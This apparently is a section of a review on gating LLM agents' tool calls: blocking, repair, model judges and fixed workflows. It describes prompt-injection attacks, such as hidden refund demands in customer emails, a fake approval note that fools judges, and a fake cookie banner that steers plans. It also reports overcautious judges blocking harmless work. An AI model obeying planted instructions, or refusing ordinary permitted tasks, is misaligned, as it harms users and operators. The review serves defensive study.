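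Gu and Zhu acknowledge that real agents may adapt after a refusal, repeat the same call or give up. If one refusal makes the agent drop the $900 refund, opening the attachment does little harm and the permissive gate is fine. But the run fails under that gate if the agent never drops the refund.

Evidence from coding agents suggests that many agents adapt after a warning. *StateMirror* (2026) gave agents a specific warning about 100 hallucinated tool calls, and they replaced 95% of them with valid ones. But an agent has little reason to repeat an honest mistake, and it may persist longer when hidden instructions remain in its context.

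Gu and Zhu report only one test with simulated attacks, and it used a script instead of a language model. In 10,000 runs at each attack rate, the gate allowed no unauthorized deployments and refused about 1.5 legitimate but early steps per run. Every run finished because the script always went on to the next correct step after a refusal. The test therefore can't show whether a stricter gate saves calls with real agents. An operator could look for such savings in its own logs by counting the refusals that follow each permitted step.

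### Suggesting or making a repair

A gate can reduce retries by showing the agent what it would allow. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) present a gate that does this for agents that follow written manuals, such as a company's travel rules. They found that if a gate only blocks, an agent can keep proposing forbidden calls until it fails the task.

The software turns the manual into rules about the arguments and order of calls. It then treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment chooses the results. For each state, it computes which calls are unsafe and which bring the task closer to completion.

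If the agent tries to book a trip before checking the distance, the gate blocks the booking and suggests doing the check first. If the agent requests a business-class seat without an urgent reason, the gate can return corrected arguments. It also blocks the agent from ending the run before making the booking. It allows safe detours, with a reminder of what remains to be done.

Anand and colleagues report that small open models with this gate followed manuals better than proprietary models without one, in tests covering eight kinds of task. The gate still depends on a language model to interpret the request and some tool results, so it could apply the wrong rule if the model misreads them.

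This advice conflicts with the secrecy that Gu and Zhu assume. They warn that an attacker could use an agent's requests to find out what a gate protects. A shop loses little by telling the agent that refunds above $100 need approval, but it may not want to reveal the exact pattern that triggers a fraud check.

*AgentVisor* (2026), a defense against hidden instructions, returns an error that identifies the rule a call broke, the reason, the conditions for a valid call and the goal the agent may still pursue. The agent then revises the call once and runs it immediately. The revised call could also break a rule, so an operator that needs a guarantee should put it through the gate again.

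The gate can instead change the action and run the changed version, which saves a model call. But it must report the change to the agent. If the gate reduces a $140 refund to $100 and reports only "refund paid", the agent will probably tell the customer to expect $140.

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) proposes a safer rule for a related problem, in which software accidentally changes a command on its way to the program that runs it. The system may repair the call to restore the command the agent intended. If it can't, it refuses the call and tells the agent what it didn't run and why.

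### Repair as a projection

Miller (2026), in *Controlled Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a general method for replacing forbidden actions. The gate leaves a permitted action unchanged and replaces a forbidden one with the nearest permitted action, an operation mathematicians call projection. If no action is permitted, the gate uses a fixed fallback, such as stopping.

For a proposal d in state s, the projection is

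G(d, s) = the permitted action a with the smallest distance |a − d|

If the shop permits refunds from $0 to $100, a proposal of $140 becomes $100, while a proposal of $60 stays at $60.

Miller argues that such a gate can't make an agent less stable, because projection is non-expansive. This means that two proposals never end up farther apart than they started:

|G(d₁, s) − G(d₂, s)| ≤ |d₁ − d₂|

The claim requires the set of permitted actions to include its own boundary and to be convex, meaning it contains everything between any two of its members. Miller allows any distance that comes from a norm (a general mathematical measure of length), which is too broad. The result holds for ordinary straight-line distance, but other norms can make several permitted actions equally near.

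Many business rules aren't convex. A shop might allow only a rejected claim or a full $140 refund. Projection would turn a proposal of $69 into $0 and a proposal of $71 into $140, so a $2 difference between proposals would become a $140 difference between refunds. Other actions have no obvious distance between them, so someone would have to decide whether canceling an order is closer to replacing the item or to offering a voucher.

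Miller also assumes that small changes in what the agent observes cause only limited changes in what it proposes. A language model's proposals, however, can differ widely on identical input. Projection may bring those proposals closer together, but the theorem puts no useful limit on how far apart they start.

The experiments, motivated mainly by ships, simulated moving agents that had to avoid collisions and stay out of forbidden areas. They used small neural networks, not language models. Miller compared 30 runs of each setup.

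| Gate | Steps that broke a rule | Average change to the proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Nearest permitted action | 83.2% | 12.74 |
| Fixed fallback for forbidden actions | 3.3% | 10.37 |

Repair did worse than the fallback on both measures. An exact projection always returns a permitted action, so the software evidently failed to compute an exact projection most of the time. Miller attributes this to approximate calculations and to rules that were non-convex or linked several agents, and suggests combining repair with a fallback. A gate can do this by checking each repaired action and using the fallback if it is still forbidden.

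The journal article's abstract nevertheless states that repair consistently beat the fallback. The abstract of the March 2026 preprint of *Controlled Agentic AI Systems* matches the data, ranking the fallback higher on compliance.

The published standard deviation and test statistics imply that the 3.3% average comes from one of the 30 fallback runs, which broke a rule at every step, while the other 29 broke none. Miller doesn't report whether the agents reached their destinations, so any loss in capability is unknown.

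In another simulation, several agents trained a shared model, and Miller concluded that the gate made their actions more stable. The variance of their actions was only 0.012 on a set of test states, but there is no figure without the gate to compare it with. The gate also changed actions by only 0.033 on average, so the low variance may have come mostly from the model, which had settled by then.

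### Why repair does not make runs converge

Even a perfect projection wouldn't necessarily make an agent's runs more alike. With refunds limited to $0–100, for example, the result still depends on which refunds the agent proposes.

| Proposals in two runs | After repair | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 and $180 | $100 and $100 | $40 | $0 |
| $80 and $140 | $80 and $100 | $60 | $20 |
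| $20 and $80 | $20 and $80 | $60 | $60 |

To guarantee convergence, the gate would have to be a contracting map. That requires a fixed number k below 1 such that, for every pair of proposals,

|G(d₁) − G(d₂)| ≤ k|d₁ − d₂|

Repeatedly applying a contracting map brings all proposals toward a single value. A projection leaves $20 and $80 unchanged however often the gate applies it, so it isn't a contraction for any k below 1.

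The same is true of any gate that leaves permitted actions unchanged, such as the one that allowed both a $60 refund and a replacement grinder. The gate could remove such differences only by changing actions that broke no rule.

For example, a gate could move every permitted refund halfway toward $50. Proposals of $20 and $80 would become $35 and $65, which halves the difference. But a customer owed $20 would get too much, and one owed $80 would get too little. Even when both runs agree on $100, the amount may be wrong, because a customer owed $140 would be underpaid both times. A fixed procedure that calculates the refund from the order record would be a better way to make the runs agree.

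### Blocking, repairing, escalating or leaving alone

The governance layer should normally let an action through unchanged if it breaks no rule and can't lead to a situation where breaking one is unavoidable. The main exception is a step that the agent doesn't need and that often leads to repeated refusals. Before blocking or changing such a step, the operator should use recorded tasks to check that agents perform equally well without it, since a step that looks optional may supply facts needed for a correct decision.

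Blocking is best when the agent has several permitted ways to continue. An agent that can't refund $140 on its own could ask for approval or offer a new grinder, and it knows from the conversation which option the customer would prefer. The refusal should give the reason and a permitted next step unless that would reveal something an attacker could use.

Repair suits errors with only one reasonable correction, such as a date in the wrong format. The gate should check the corrected call and tell the agent what changed. It shouldn't reduce a $140 refund to $100, because the amount is part of the decision. The shop's rule requires approval for a large refund, and reducing the refund isn't a substitute for that approval.

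Escalation is for decisions that need a person's authority or judgment, and for agents that keep making the same forbidden proposal. In the attachment example, the shop could hand a case to a supervisor after two refused requests for $900, which would limit each run to three model calls. But with a at 0.5 and b at 0.9, about 41% of cases (0.5 × 0.9²) would reach the supervisor. If the agent can settle them without the attachment, refusing the attachment would be cheaper.

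## Using a model as the judge of proposed actions

For rules that depend on meaning, such as whether a customer has described damage, a gate can use a second language model, called a judge, to assess each proposed action. Judges make mistakes, so the operator has to decide how many harmless actions it is willing to block in order to catch more violations. In published tests, judges usually made agents safer, but their effect on task completion ranged from almost none to preventing most tasks from being completed.

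### From a score to a decision

Ray gives the example of an assistant that must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can compare the recipient with the list, but deciding whether the email contains personal data requires a judge. Splitting the rule this way makes sense because the judge then reads only emails to unapproved recipients, so its mistakes can't block emails to approved ones.

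In Ray's experiments, the judge rates each proposal from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly a violation). The gate divides the rating by 100 to get a score s, and blocks the proposal if

s ≥ θ

where θ is a threshold the operator chooses. The false-block rate is the share of permitted proposals with scores at or above θ. The miss rate is the share of violations with scores below it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks.

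Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of which break the rule. With invented but plausible error rates, two thresholds might give these results.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations blocked | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Violations missed | 5 (25%) | 1 (5%) |
| Permitted actions blocked | 49 of 980 (5%) | 294 of 980 (30%) |
| Share of all blocks that are mistakes | 77% | 94% |

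Most blocks are mistakes at either threshold because violations are rare. The lower threshold catches four more violations but blocks 245 more permitted actions, or about 61 for each extra violation caught. The lower threshold is worth using only if a missed violation does more harm than 61 false blocks. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing between the thresholds, because a gate that allowed every action would be right 98% of the time, which is more accurate than either threshold.

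Longer runs are also more likely to include a false block. If the judge's errors are independent, a run of ten permitted actions has a 40% chance of at least one false block at the higher threshold and a 97% chance at the lower one.

### The best trade-off a judge can offer

Plotting the false-block rate against the miss rate for every possible decision rule gives a region, and its lower edge is the best available trade-off. Ray defines this curve as

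roc(β) = the lowest false-block rate of any rule that misses at most a share β of violations

and proves that no rule, combination of judges or extra software using the same information can do better. The proof uses a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For each thing the gate might observe, such as a score of 0.7, one can ask how much more often it occurs with violations than with permitted actions. The best gate blocks the observations with the highest ratios first. If a gate allowed one of these and blocked something with a lower ratio instead, swapping them would catch more violations for the same number of false blocks.

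A gate can reach some points on the curve only by choosing between thresholds at random. In the example, a gate that chose between the two thresholds by coin toss for each proposal would miss 15% of violations and block 17.5% of permitted actions. An operator that wants similar cases to get the same decision should accept a fixed threshold, even if the operator's ideal trade-off lies between two thresholds.

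The limit depends on what information the gate receives. A gate that receives only one judge's score can't improve on that score's curve, but a second judge's score may add information the first lacks. In a small comparison, Ray averaged the scores of three judges, and the average separated violations from permitted actions slightly better than the best single judge. All three judges still read the same text, so no combination of their scores can beat the best curve achievable from that text.

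Giving the judge better information can lower the curve. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction behind one call came from the user, and the instruction behind the other came from a tool's output, which has no authority to give instructions. A judge that sees only the calls can't tell them apart, so it would be right half the time. When Ray added the source of the instruction, a judge with 7 billion parameters ranked 96.7% of pairs correctly, counting ties as half. Smaller judges could make little or no use of the added information, with a 3-billion-parameter judge reaching 56.1% and a 0.5-billion-parameter judge staying at 50%.

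### Why refusals change the trade-off

The curve assumes that the gate's decisions don't affect what the agent proposes next. Live agents violate this assumption, because they react to refusals.

Ray proves that an operator can't, in general, find the best trade-off for a live agent from judge scores and logs of ungated runs. The operator has to observe how the agent responds to refusals. The proof uses a pair of systems like the following two assistants. They behave identically without a gate, and their proposals receive identical scores. Each begins by proposing to email a customer's address to a stranger. After a refusal, the first gives up, while the second rewords the email and tries again. The second needs more intervention to keep safe, but the operator can't tell the two apart from the old logs.

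A gate that keeps a record of its refusals can also do better than a fixed threshold. In a two-step model invented by Ray, a refused agent makes a second proposal, which always scores 0.2. That second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first scored high, but only 2% of the time if the first scored low. To keep unsafe runs to 5%, a gate that uses the first score wrongly blocks an average of 0.55 proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for gates that apply one threshold at both steps. The numbers are specific to this invented model, but the principle would apply to an agent that keeps rewording a refused email.

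### How judges performed

Ray had 23 judges score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents: 97 ordinary user requests and 35 goals that an attacker tries to plant. Judges are usually rated by the chance that they score a random violation above a random permitted item. In this test, that chance ranged from 66% to 86%, and larger models were not reliably better. The test was unusually hard because the judges saw the instructions without the conversation or any tool call, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless out of context.

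This summary doesn't determine how a judge performs at a particular threshold. Three judges all scored about 81% on it, but their curves differed visibly where false blocks were few. Ray therefore recommends setting a concrete target, such as at most 5% misses with at most 10% false blocks.

Ray used conformal calibration to choose thresholds. The operator collects violations with known scores and sets the threshold low enough that a new violation should be missed no more often than the target rate. This guarantee holds only on average, and only if future violations resemble the collected ones. A 5% target requires at least 19 violations, but each half of Ray's data had only 17 or 18. As a result, for all 23 judges, the only threshold that met the target blocked everything. With a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests.

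Judges can do much better when violations are easier to recognize. On 60 tool calls that Ray wrote or selected, a 7-billion-parameter judge with the same 10% target missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of permitted calls. Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety classifier from Meta, also varied by type of violation, catching 85% of the violations in those tool calls but only 54% of AgentDojo's planted goals, with similar false-block rates.

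An attacker can also mislead the judge. Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a threshold of 0.5, the note raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. A gate that looked up the approval in a database would not have this weakness.

Ray then tested judges in a live gate, with a small Qwen model as the agent. Each setup had 949 runs in which an attacker hid instructions in tool results.

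| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most actions. The loss of capability was clearest on 560 runs of office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The judge blocked 85% of calls, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The drop in successful attacks with the larger judge could be due to chance. Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges on the static test, did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried in the live agent.

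In a second experiment, Ray compared the same 389 combinations of task and attack with and without the 3-billion-parameter judge. The judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five attacks succeeded only when it was present. Ray attributes these five to refusals that led the agent to take different steps. Some may be ordinary variation between runs, however, because the agent without the judge allowed 45 successful attacks on these combinations the first time and 38 the second.

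### When the judge's own verdict varies

Google now offers companies a judge as part of its Gemini platform, in a preview called semantic governance policies. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call*, the judge runs outside the agent and compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with rules that a legal or compliance team writes in plain language. If the call fails either check, it doesn't run, and the agent receives a denial message instead of the model's response. The system logs the verdict and the judge's reasons.

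Google's example is a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule is that unreleased quarterly results can be sent only to company addresses. The judge approves an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. A company could enforce part of the rule about quarterly results without a judge, since a program can check whether an address ends in the company's domain.

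Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warns that "because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." The governance layer can therefore add its own variation. If an agent proposes the same permitted action in every run, but the judge allows it 90% of the time and a refusal ends the task, the outcome consistency of the agent's runs falls from 1 to 0.64.

Sehrawat recommends trying the policies in a dry-run mode, which records verdicts without enforcing them, and using them alongside other controls. An operator could submit the same logged proposals several times in this mode. If the verdicts differ, the operator could add a missing fact to the agent's instructions, such as the date of the earnings release, or replace the written rule with an exact check. The preview doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, so an operator that needs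 every action checked has to turn streaming off.

### Predicting consequences before acting

A judge can also try to predict what an action will lead to. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested gates that use a model to forecast the risks of each proposed action and return risky proposals to the agent for revision. The two benchmarks covered digital workflows and simulated household tasks. The table shows the change in points, on scales from 0 to 100, compared with the same agent without predictions.

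| Agent's model | Safety, digital | Task completion, digital | Safe task success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +5.78 | −4.66 | −1.50 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +10.09 | −8.43 | −7.14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +8.29 | −1.22 | −0.62 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +2.69 | +0.09 | +12.60 |

The gate made all four agents safer on digital workflows, but three completed less of their work. The household column comes closest to measuring compliant task completion, because it counts only runs that finished the task and passed the safety checks. The gate clearly improved only Gemini's score in that column. It also used about 6.3 times as many tokens per digital task as the agent alone, averaged across the four models.

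GPT-5.6-Terra also completed less work when Zhao and colleagues offered the predictions only as optional advice, without blocking any actions. Its completion score fell by 6.50 points, more than it did with the gate. The predictions were often poor. In separate tests on recorded runs, models could score well on accuracy while missing many risky actions, because most actions were harmless. They were usually worse at predicting risks several steps ahead.

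The researchers also tested deliberately bad predictions. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the real feedback with irrelevant text raised the safety score by a further 3.46 points and lowered the completion score by 10.49. When the researchers inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 but completion was only 13.7. Some of the benefit of predictive gates may therefore come from interrupting the agent, regardless of the prediction's content.

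### Revising a plan instead of ending it

A message can contain both a legitimate request and an attack. Suppose a customer's email about the cracked grinder also contains hidden text demanding a $900 refund. A judge that can only allow or block may end the whole case when it detects the attack.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes TRIAD, a system whose judge has three options. "Proceed" runs the action, "refuse" makes the agent decline the task, and "update" returns an explanation of what is wrong so that the agent can revise its plan. In the grinder case, the judge would tell the agent to ignore the $900 demand and continue with the customer's claim. The judge checks every revision, and the run ends if three attempts don't produce an acceptable one. In a sample of cases where the judge asked for an update, 93% needed only one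 further round.

To train the judge, the researchers collected agents' runs and had GPT-5.4 write an explanation and a decision for each. They then tested it with four agents on tasks where a tool result contained an attacker's instruction. On average, successful attacks fell from 69.0% to 7.8% of runs, and completion of the user's task rose from 41.5% to 72.7%.

The completion figure includes runs in which the attack also succeeded, so it is only an upper limit on compliant completion. With TRIAD, at least 64.9% of runs must have completed the task without a successful attack (72.7 − 7.8). Without TRIAD, at most 31.0% can have done so, because the attack succeeded in all the others. TRIAD therefore at least doubled compliant completion under attack.

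TRIAD did worse on a set of harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that mainly tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Scores fell by 8 to 14 points, mostly because the agents refused more often. Qwen3-32B, for example, refused 1.1% of the harmless tasks without TRIAD and 17.0% with it. TRIAD also increased that model's average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds.

### A small measured loss on ordinary tasks

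*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Oracle that can allow an action, allow it with feedback so the agent can correct course, ask the user to confirm it, or block it. Program code checks which agents may communicate and in what format, and judges look for planted instructions, unrequested actions and messages outside an agent's role. The researchers tested the system on six benchmarks with three agents.

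| Agent's model | Successful attacks, without and with | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% and 4.8% | 50.0% and 48.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% and 4.2% | 50.7% and 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% and 8.8% | 59.0% and 58.4% |

Each completion figure has a margin of error of 2.1 points. Kachuee and colleagues consider utility preserved if adding the gate lowers the score by no more than this margin. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the lowest passing score is 47.9%, so 48.4% passes. This test is lenient, and using fewer tasks makes it easier to pass because the margin widens. The evidence rules out a large loss on these benchmarks but not a small one. If the two measurements were independent, the drop of 1.6 points would have a margin of about 3.0, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 1.4. Comparing results task by task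 would narrow this range.

### Why some designs lose more work than others

The clearest difference is how readily the judge flags ordinary actions. Kachuee and colleagues tuned their judges on separate data to wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless cases, and instructed them to allow anything ambiguous. The judge that checks for unrequested actions also skips tool calls that only read data. In the example with 1,000 proposals, a 1% false-block rate would block about ten permitted actions, compared with 294 at the lower threshold.

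AgentDoG, another judge in the same tests, cut GPT-5.6-Terra's completion of ordinary tasks from 50.0% to 25.5%. In one case it blocked a web search for the name of the Zodiac Killer, an unidentified murderer, and the agent gave no answer. A later version of AgentDoG let one agent query a database but blocked the message carrying the result to a second agent, which was supposed to email it, so the email said the data were unavailable.

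What happens after a judge flags a plan matters as much as the judgment itself. Sun and colleagues put several judges into TRIAD's revision loop, with Qwen3-32B as the agent and attacks hidden in tool results.

| Judge in the loop | Successful attacks | User's task completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard, an earlier judge | 4.2% | 0.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 4.8% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
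| The same model after training | 6.1% | 61.6% | 13.9% |

All three judges caught most attacks, and the loop included the option to revise a plan in every case, so neither detection nor revision explains the difference in completed tasks. The training taught the judge to tell a harmful request from a legitimate one that contains an attack, but it also let slightly more attacks succeed.

The content of the feedback probably matters too. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, agents completed less work when irrelevant text replaced the judge's explanation, although the replacement may also have changed which actions the gate blocked.

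MAS-Guard's completion figures exclude tasks under attack, where it can block legitimate requests along with the attacks. In one recorded case, a user's request for a summary of research on quantum computing had a malicious instruction attached. MAS-Guard blocked the whole message, so the attack failed but the user got no summary. TRIAD is better suited to such cases, but it refuses more harmless requests. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, even completing every attacked task would raise overall completion by at most 0.1 points, far less than the 8 to 14 points that TRIAD's agents lost on AgentHarm's harmless tasks. An operator who faces so few attacks would need to justify that loss by the harm the attacks could do.

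## Putting the order of steps in code

An operator can also have an ordinary program run the steps in a set order and call the model only for narrow tasks, such as classifying a message or wording a reply. Because the model no longer chooses the next step, most of the differences between runs of a routine task disappear. But the program will mishandle any case that nobody wrote a branch for, unless it can recognize the case and pass it on.

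### The refund agent as a program

The shop could replace its refund agent with this program:

1. Code takes the customer's identity from the login and loads the order. It stops if the order belongs to someone else.
2. The model reads the customer's message and returns one of four labels: "damaged", "not delivered", "changed mind" or "other". Code rejects any other output, and sends cases labeled "other" to a person.
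3. If the item is damaged, code asks the customer to choose between a refund and a replacement.
4. For a refund, code takes the price from the order record. If it is above $100, code waits for a supervisor's approval.
5. Code pays the refund or ships the replacement. The model words the reply, and code fills in the amount.

In the earlier example of the cracked grinder, the customer received $140, or $60 and the grinder, or a new grinder, depending on the run. The program never offers $60 because it contains no instruction to do so, and the customer now chooses between $140 and a new grinder.

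| What can differ between runs | Free agent | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Order of lookups and tool calls | Yes | Only if the label or the customer's choice differs |
| Refund amount | Yes | No |
| Refund or replacement | Depends on the agent | Depends on the customer |
| Label for the message | Not applicable | Yes |
| Wording of the reply | Yes | Yes |
| Supervisor's decision | Yes | Yes |

The most important remaining difference between runs is the label. Suppose a customer writes "it came in two pieces", and the model returns "damaged" in 95% of runs and "other" in 5%. The code then sends identical messages down different branches. This variation is still easier to manage than a free agent's, because the shop can test that one model call by itself.

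### Four degrees of control

Designs differ in who decides the order of steps and when. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes the whole procedure. In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the program once, and the program must pass a series of tests before anyone uses it. In *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), programmers write functions with fixed steps, and the model's judgments determine which functions run. In CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a new plan for each request before it reads any untrusted data.

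| Design | Who sets the order of steps | What can change it from run to run |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint First | An expert, before deployment | Data or model outputs that select another written branch |
| Compiled AI | A model, once, before deployment | Data or model outputs that select another written branch |
| LLM-as-Code | Programmers within each function, the model between functions | The model's choices during the run |
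| CaMeL | A model, at the start of each run | A different plan, or data that selects another branch of it |

### Blueprint First: a procedure written by an expert

Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba tested their design on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips using data on transport, restaurants and places to stay. A plan must meet the user's stated requirements, such as a budget, and "commonsense" rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. To enforce the restaurant rule, the program removes restaurants already used from the list before the model picks the next one, so the model can't choose a repeat and the program doesn't have to reject one.

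With Claude Sonnet 4, 35.56% of the program's plans met every requirement, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a Google system in which several agents search, plan and check each other's work. Qiu and colleagues report 11 violations of commonsense rules for the program and 275 for ATLAS. But the program broke the user's stated requirements more often than ATLAS did, 336 times compared with 265.

The count of 11 can't be right if it describes the same plans as the pass rates. Only 54.44% of the program's plans passed all the commonsense checks, so even on the benchmark's smaller set of 180 tasks, 82 plans must have broken at least one rule. The paper reports results for 1,000 test tasks, but three of the program's main percentages correspond exactly to 64, 98 and 70 out of 180, so the results may come from the smaller set.

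Some of the gain must come from the expert's knowledge, because the program encodes the 13 constraints that the benchmark's scoring software checks. To separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of enforcing it, Qiu and colleagues added the same constraints to the other systems' prompts and compared all the systems on 100 tasks. The program scored 37.20, ATLAS scored 24.50, and ReAct, a standard agent that chooses its own steps, scored 17.00.

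This suggests that knowing the rules doesn't explain the whole gap. But the scores are hard to interpret, because the stated formula gives about 71 for the program and 64 for ATLAS when applied to the main results. The prompts also contained only the rules, not the expert's order of searches or the tools that combine several steps into one, so part of the remaining gap may come from expert knowledge. A fairer test would give an agent that chooses its own steps the written procedure and the same tools, with a gate that checks each action against the same rules.

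The choice of model matters too. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program's lead over ATLAS shrank to five points (40.00% compared with 35.00%).

Procedures help most when tasks follow a pattern. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks built from a few templates, the program completed 97.0% and ReAct 91.0%. The program also did better overall on ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments. But both failed there on several kinds of task, such as growing plants, that required discoveries nobody could write into a fixed procedure in advance.

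Alibaba also uses such programs to diagnose software faults. One of them blocks the copying of a server's memory until the server has stopped receiving customer traffic, because copying briefly freezes the server. Before the company added this check, about six copies per quarter involved a server still in use, and afterwards none did. The program is 332 lines long. Of 53 procedures that staff wrote with a model's help, more than 90% passed their tests within five rounds of revision. Several of the rest were delayed because the business rules contradicted each other.

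### Compiled AI: a program the model writes once

Trooskens and colleagues, most of whose lead authors work at XY.AI Labs, try to avoid most of the programming. A person describes the workflow in a structured file, and a model writes short functions that fit into tested templates. The result must pass four checks: a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run, and a comparison with known correct answers. If it fails, the model tries again using the error messages.

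The method produced a correct program for 384 of 400 test tasks (96%), each of which required choosing the right function and extracting its arguments from a request. The other 16 failed the comparison with known answers, so an operator would have found the errors before deployment. Someone has to supply those answers for a new workflow, and a program that passes can still fail on inputs unlike the tested ones.

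Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, and running it took none. Asking the model directly took 552 tokens each time, so the program becomes cheaper after

9,600 / 552 ≈ 17 uses

Repeated runs of the programs always gave identical output, while direct calls to the model did so 95% of the time, even at temperature zero.

Programs without any model calls did badly on messier inputs. On 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and scanning errors, a program that searched for fixed text patterns extracted 20.3% of key fields correctly. A version that called the model for each extraction, with a fixed prompt and output format, reached 80.0%, the same as asking the model to do the whole job. Both programs ran their steps in a fixed order, so the fixed order did not cause the first program's poor result. Only the version without model calls loses all ability to adapt during a run, although *Orchestrating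 Workflows with Declarative Deterministic—Probabilistic Composition* (Gong, 2026) makes this objection to compiled programs in general.

The extracted values can still vary or be wrong. A format check can reject a date in the amount field, but it can't detect a plausible wrong amount.

### LLM-as-Code: fixed functions, flexible order

Qi and colleagues give the model more freedom. In their example, an agent must fetch and summarize eight web pages. If the model controls the loop, it may fetch the first page twice and skip the fifth. A loop written in code visits each page exactly once, and the model only writes the summaries.

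The model can also influence which function runs next. At the refund desk, it might choose between "ask for a photo" and "check for a product recall", each a short program with its own model calls. The function that pays refunds would always run the approval check before the payment. This design makes each function predictable, but two runs could still call the functions in a different order.

Each call receives the full context of the calls that led to it but only a summary of work already finished, so the amount of text the model must read depends mainly on how deeply the calls are nested and much less on how long the task has run.

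This design, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of tasks of three kinds from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate real desktop software, in at most 15 steps each. The public leaderboard lists the same model at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The program may contain useful knowledge about the tasks, so the comparison isn't controlled. Qi and colleagues don't compare repeated runs, so the effect on consistency is unknown. They accept that freer agents may be better at exploratory work with no known structure.

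### CaMeL: a plan made before reading the data

CaMeL is designed for security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model receives the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a Python program. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text when the program calls it. Software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and can check security policies before each tool call.

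Suppose a clerk asks the agent to settle the claim in a customer's email, and the email contains a hidden demand for $900. The demand can't add a refund to the plan, because the planning model never receives it. It could still cause the second model to get the amount owed wrong, so the shop also needs a policy that refund amounts must come from the order record.

CaMeL fixes the path within a run but does less to make runs alike, because the model writes a new plan each time and two plans for the same request can differ. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between plans for the same task on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.393 on AgentDojo, whose tasks use simple tools, and 0.044 on computer-use tasks. An operator who wants similar runs would have to save a good plan and reuse it.

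Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss of capability in CaMeL's original evaluation comparatively modest. Later reruns found low completion rates in some setups. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran 16 banking tasks three times each. Without security policies, CaMeL completed 66.7% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it completed 37.5% with either model. The margins of error exceed 20 percentage points because there were so few tasks. The test had no ordinary agent for comparison, so it shows how much the policies lower completion rates but not how much the fixed plan does.

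*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, while the rival system completed 59. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL's software, which may account for some of the gap in completed tasks.

The fixed plan itself may reduce capability only slightly on such tasks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that chooses each step as it goes, under strict controls on where data may flow. Its completion rates were comparable to CaMeL's. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested their own version of CaMeL without security policies and found that the loss in capability shrank as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones.

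They built that version because the original protects only one agent at a time. In their test, one agent read a database of job applicants that contained a hidden request to email the data to an outsider. A second agent put a summary into its instructions to a third, which treated the whole message as a trusted instruction and added the email to its plan. The new version sends instructions and data separately.

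Fixed plans reduce capability more when the agent can't predict what it will find. Foerster and colleagues kept the planning model from seeing the computer's screen, so they had it write branches in advance for events such as a cookie banner. The plans averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 on AgentDojo, and a typical run left about half of the plan's steps unused. They report that the method retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but this counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28.4%. Attackers could also use a fake cookie banner to steer the agent into a branch that was already in the plan.

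### Why some loss is unavoidable

Suppose one customer writes that the grinder's lid is cracked, and another writes that the cracked lid cut her hand. A person should handle the second case, because the shop may be liable and other customers may be at risk. But the model labels both messages "damaged", so the program offers both customers a refund or a replacement and closes both cases.

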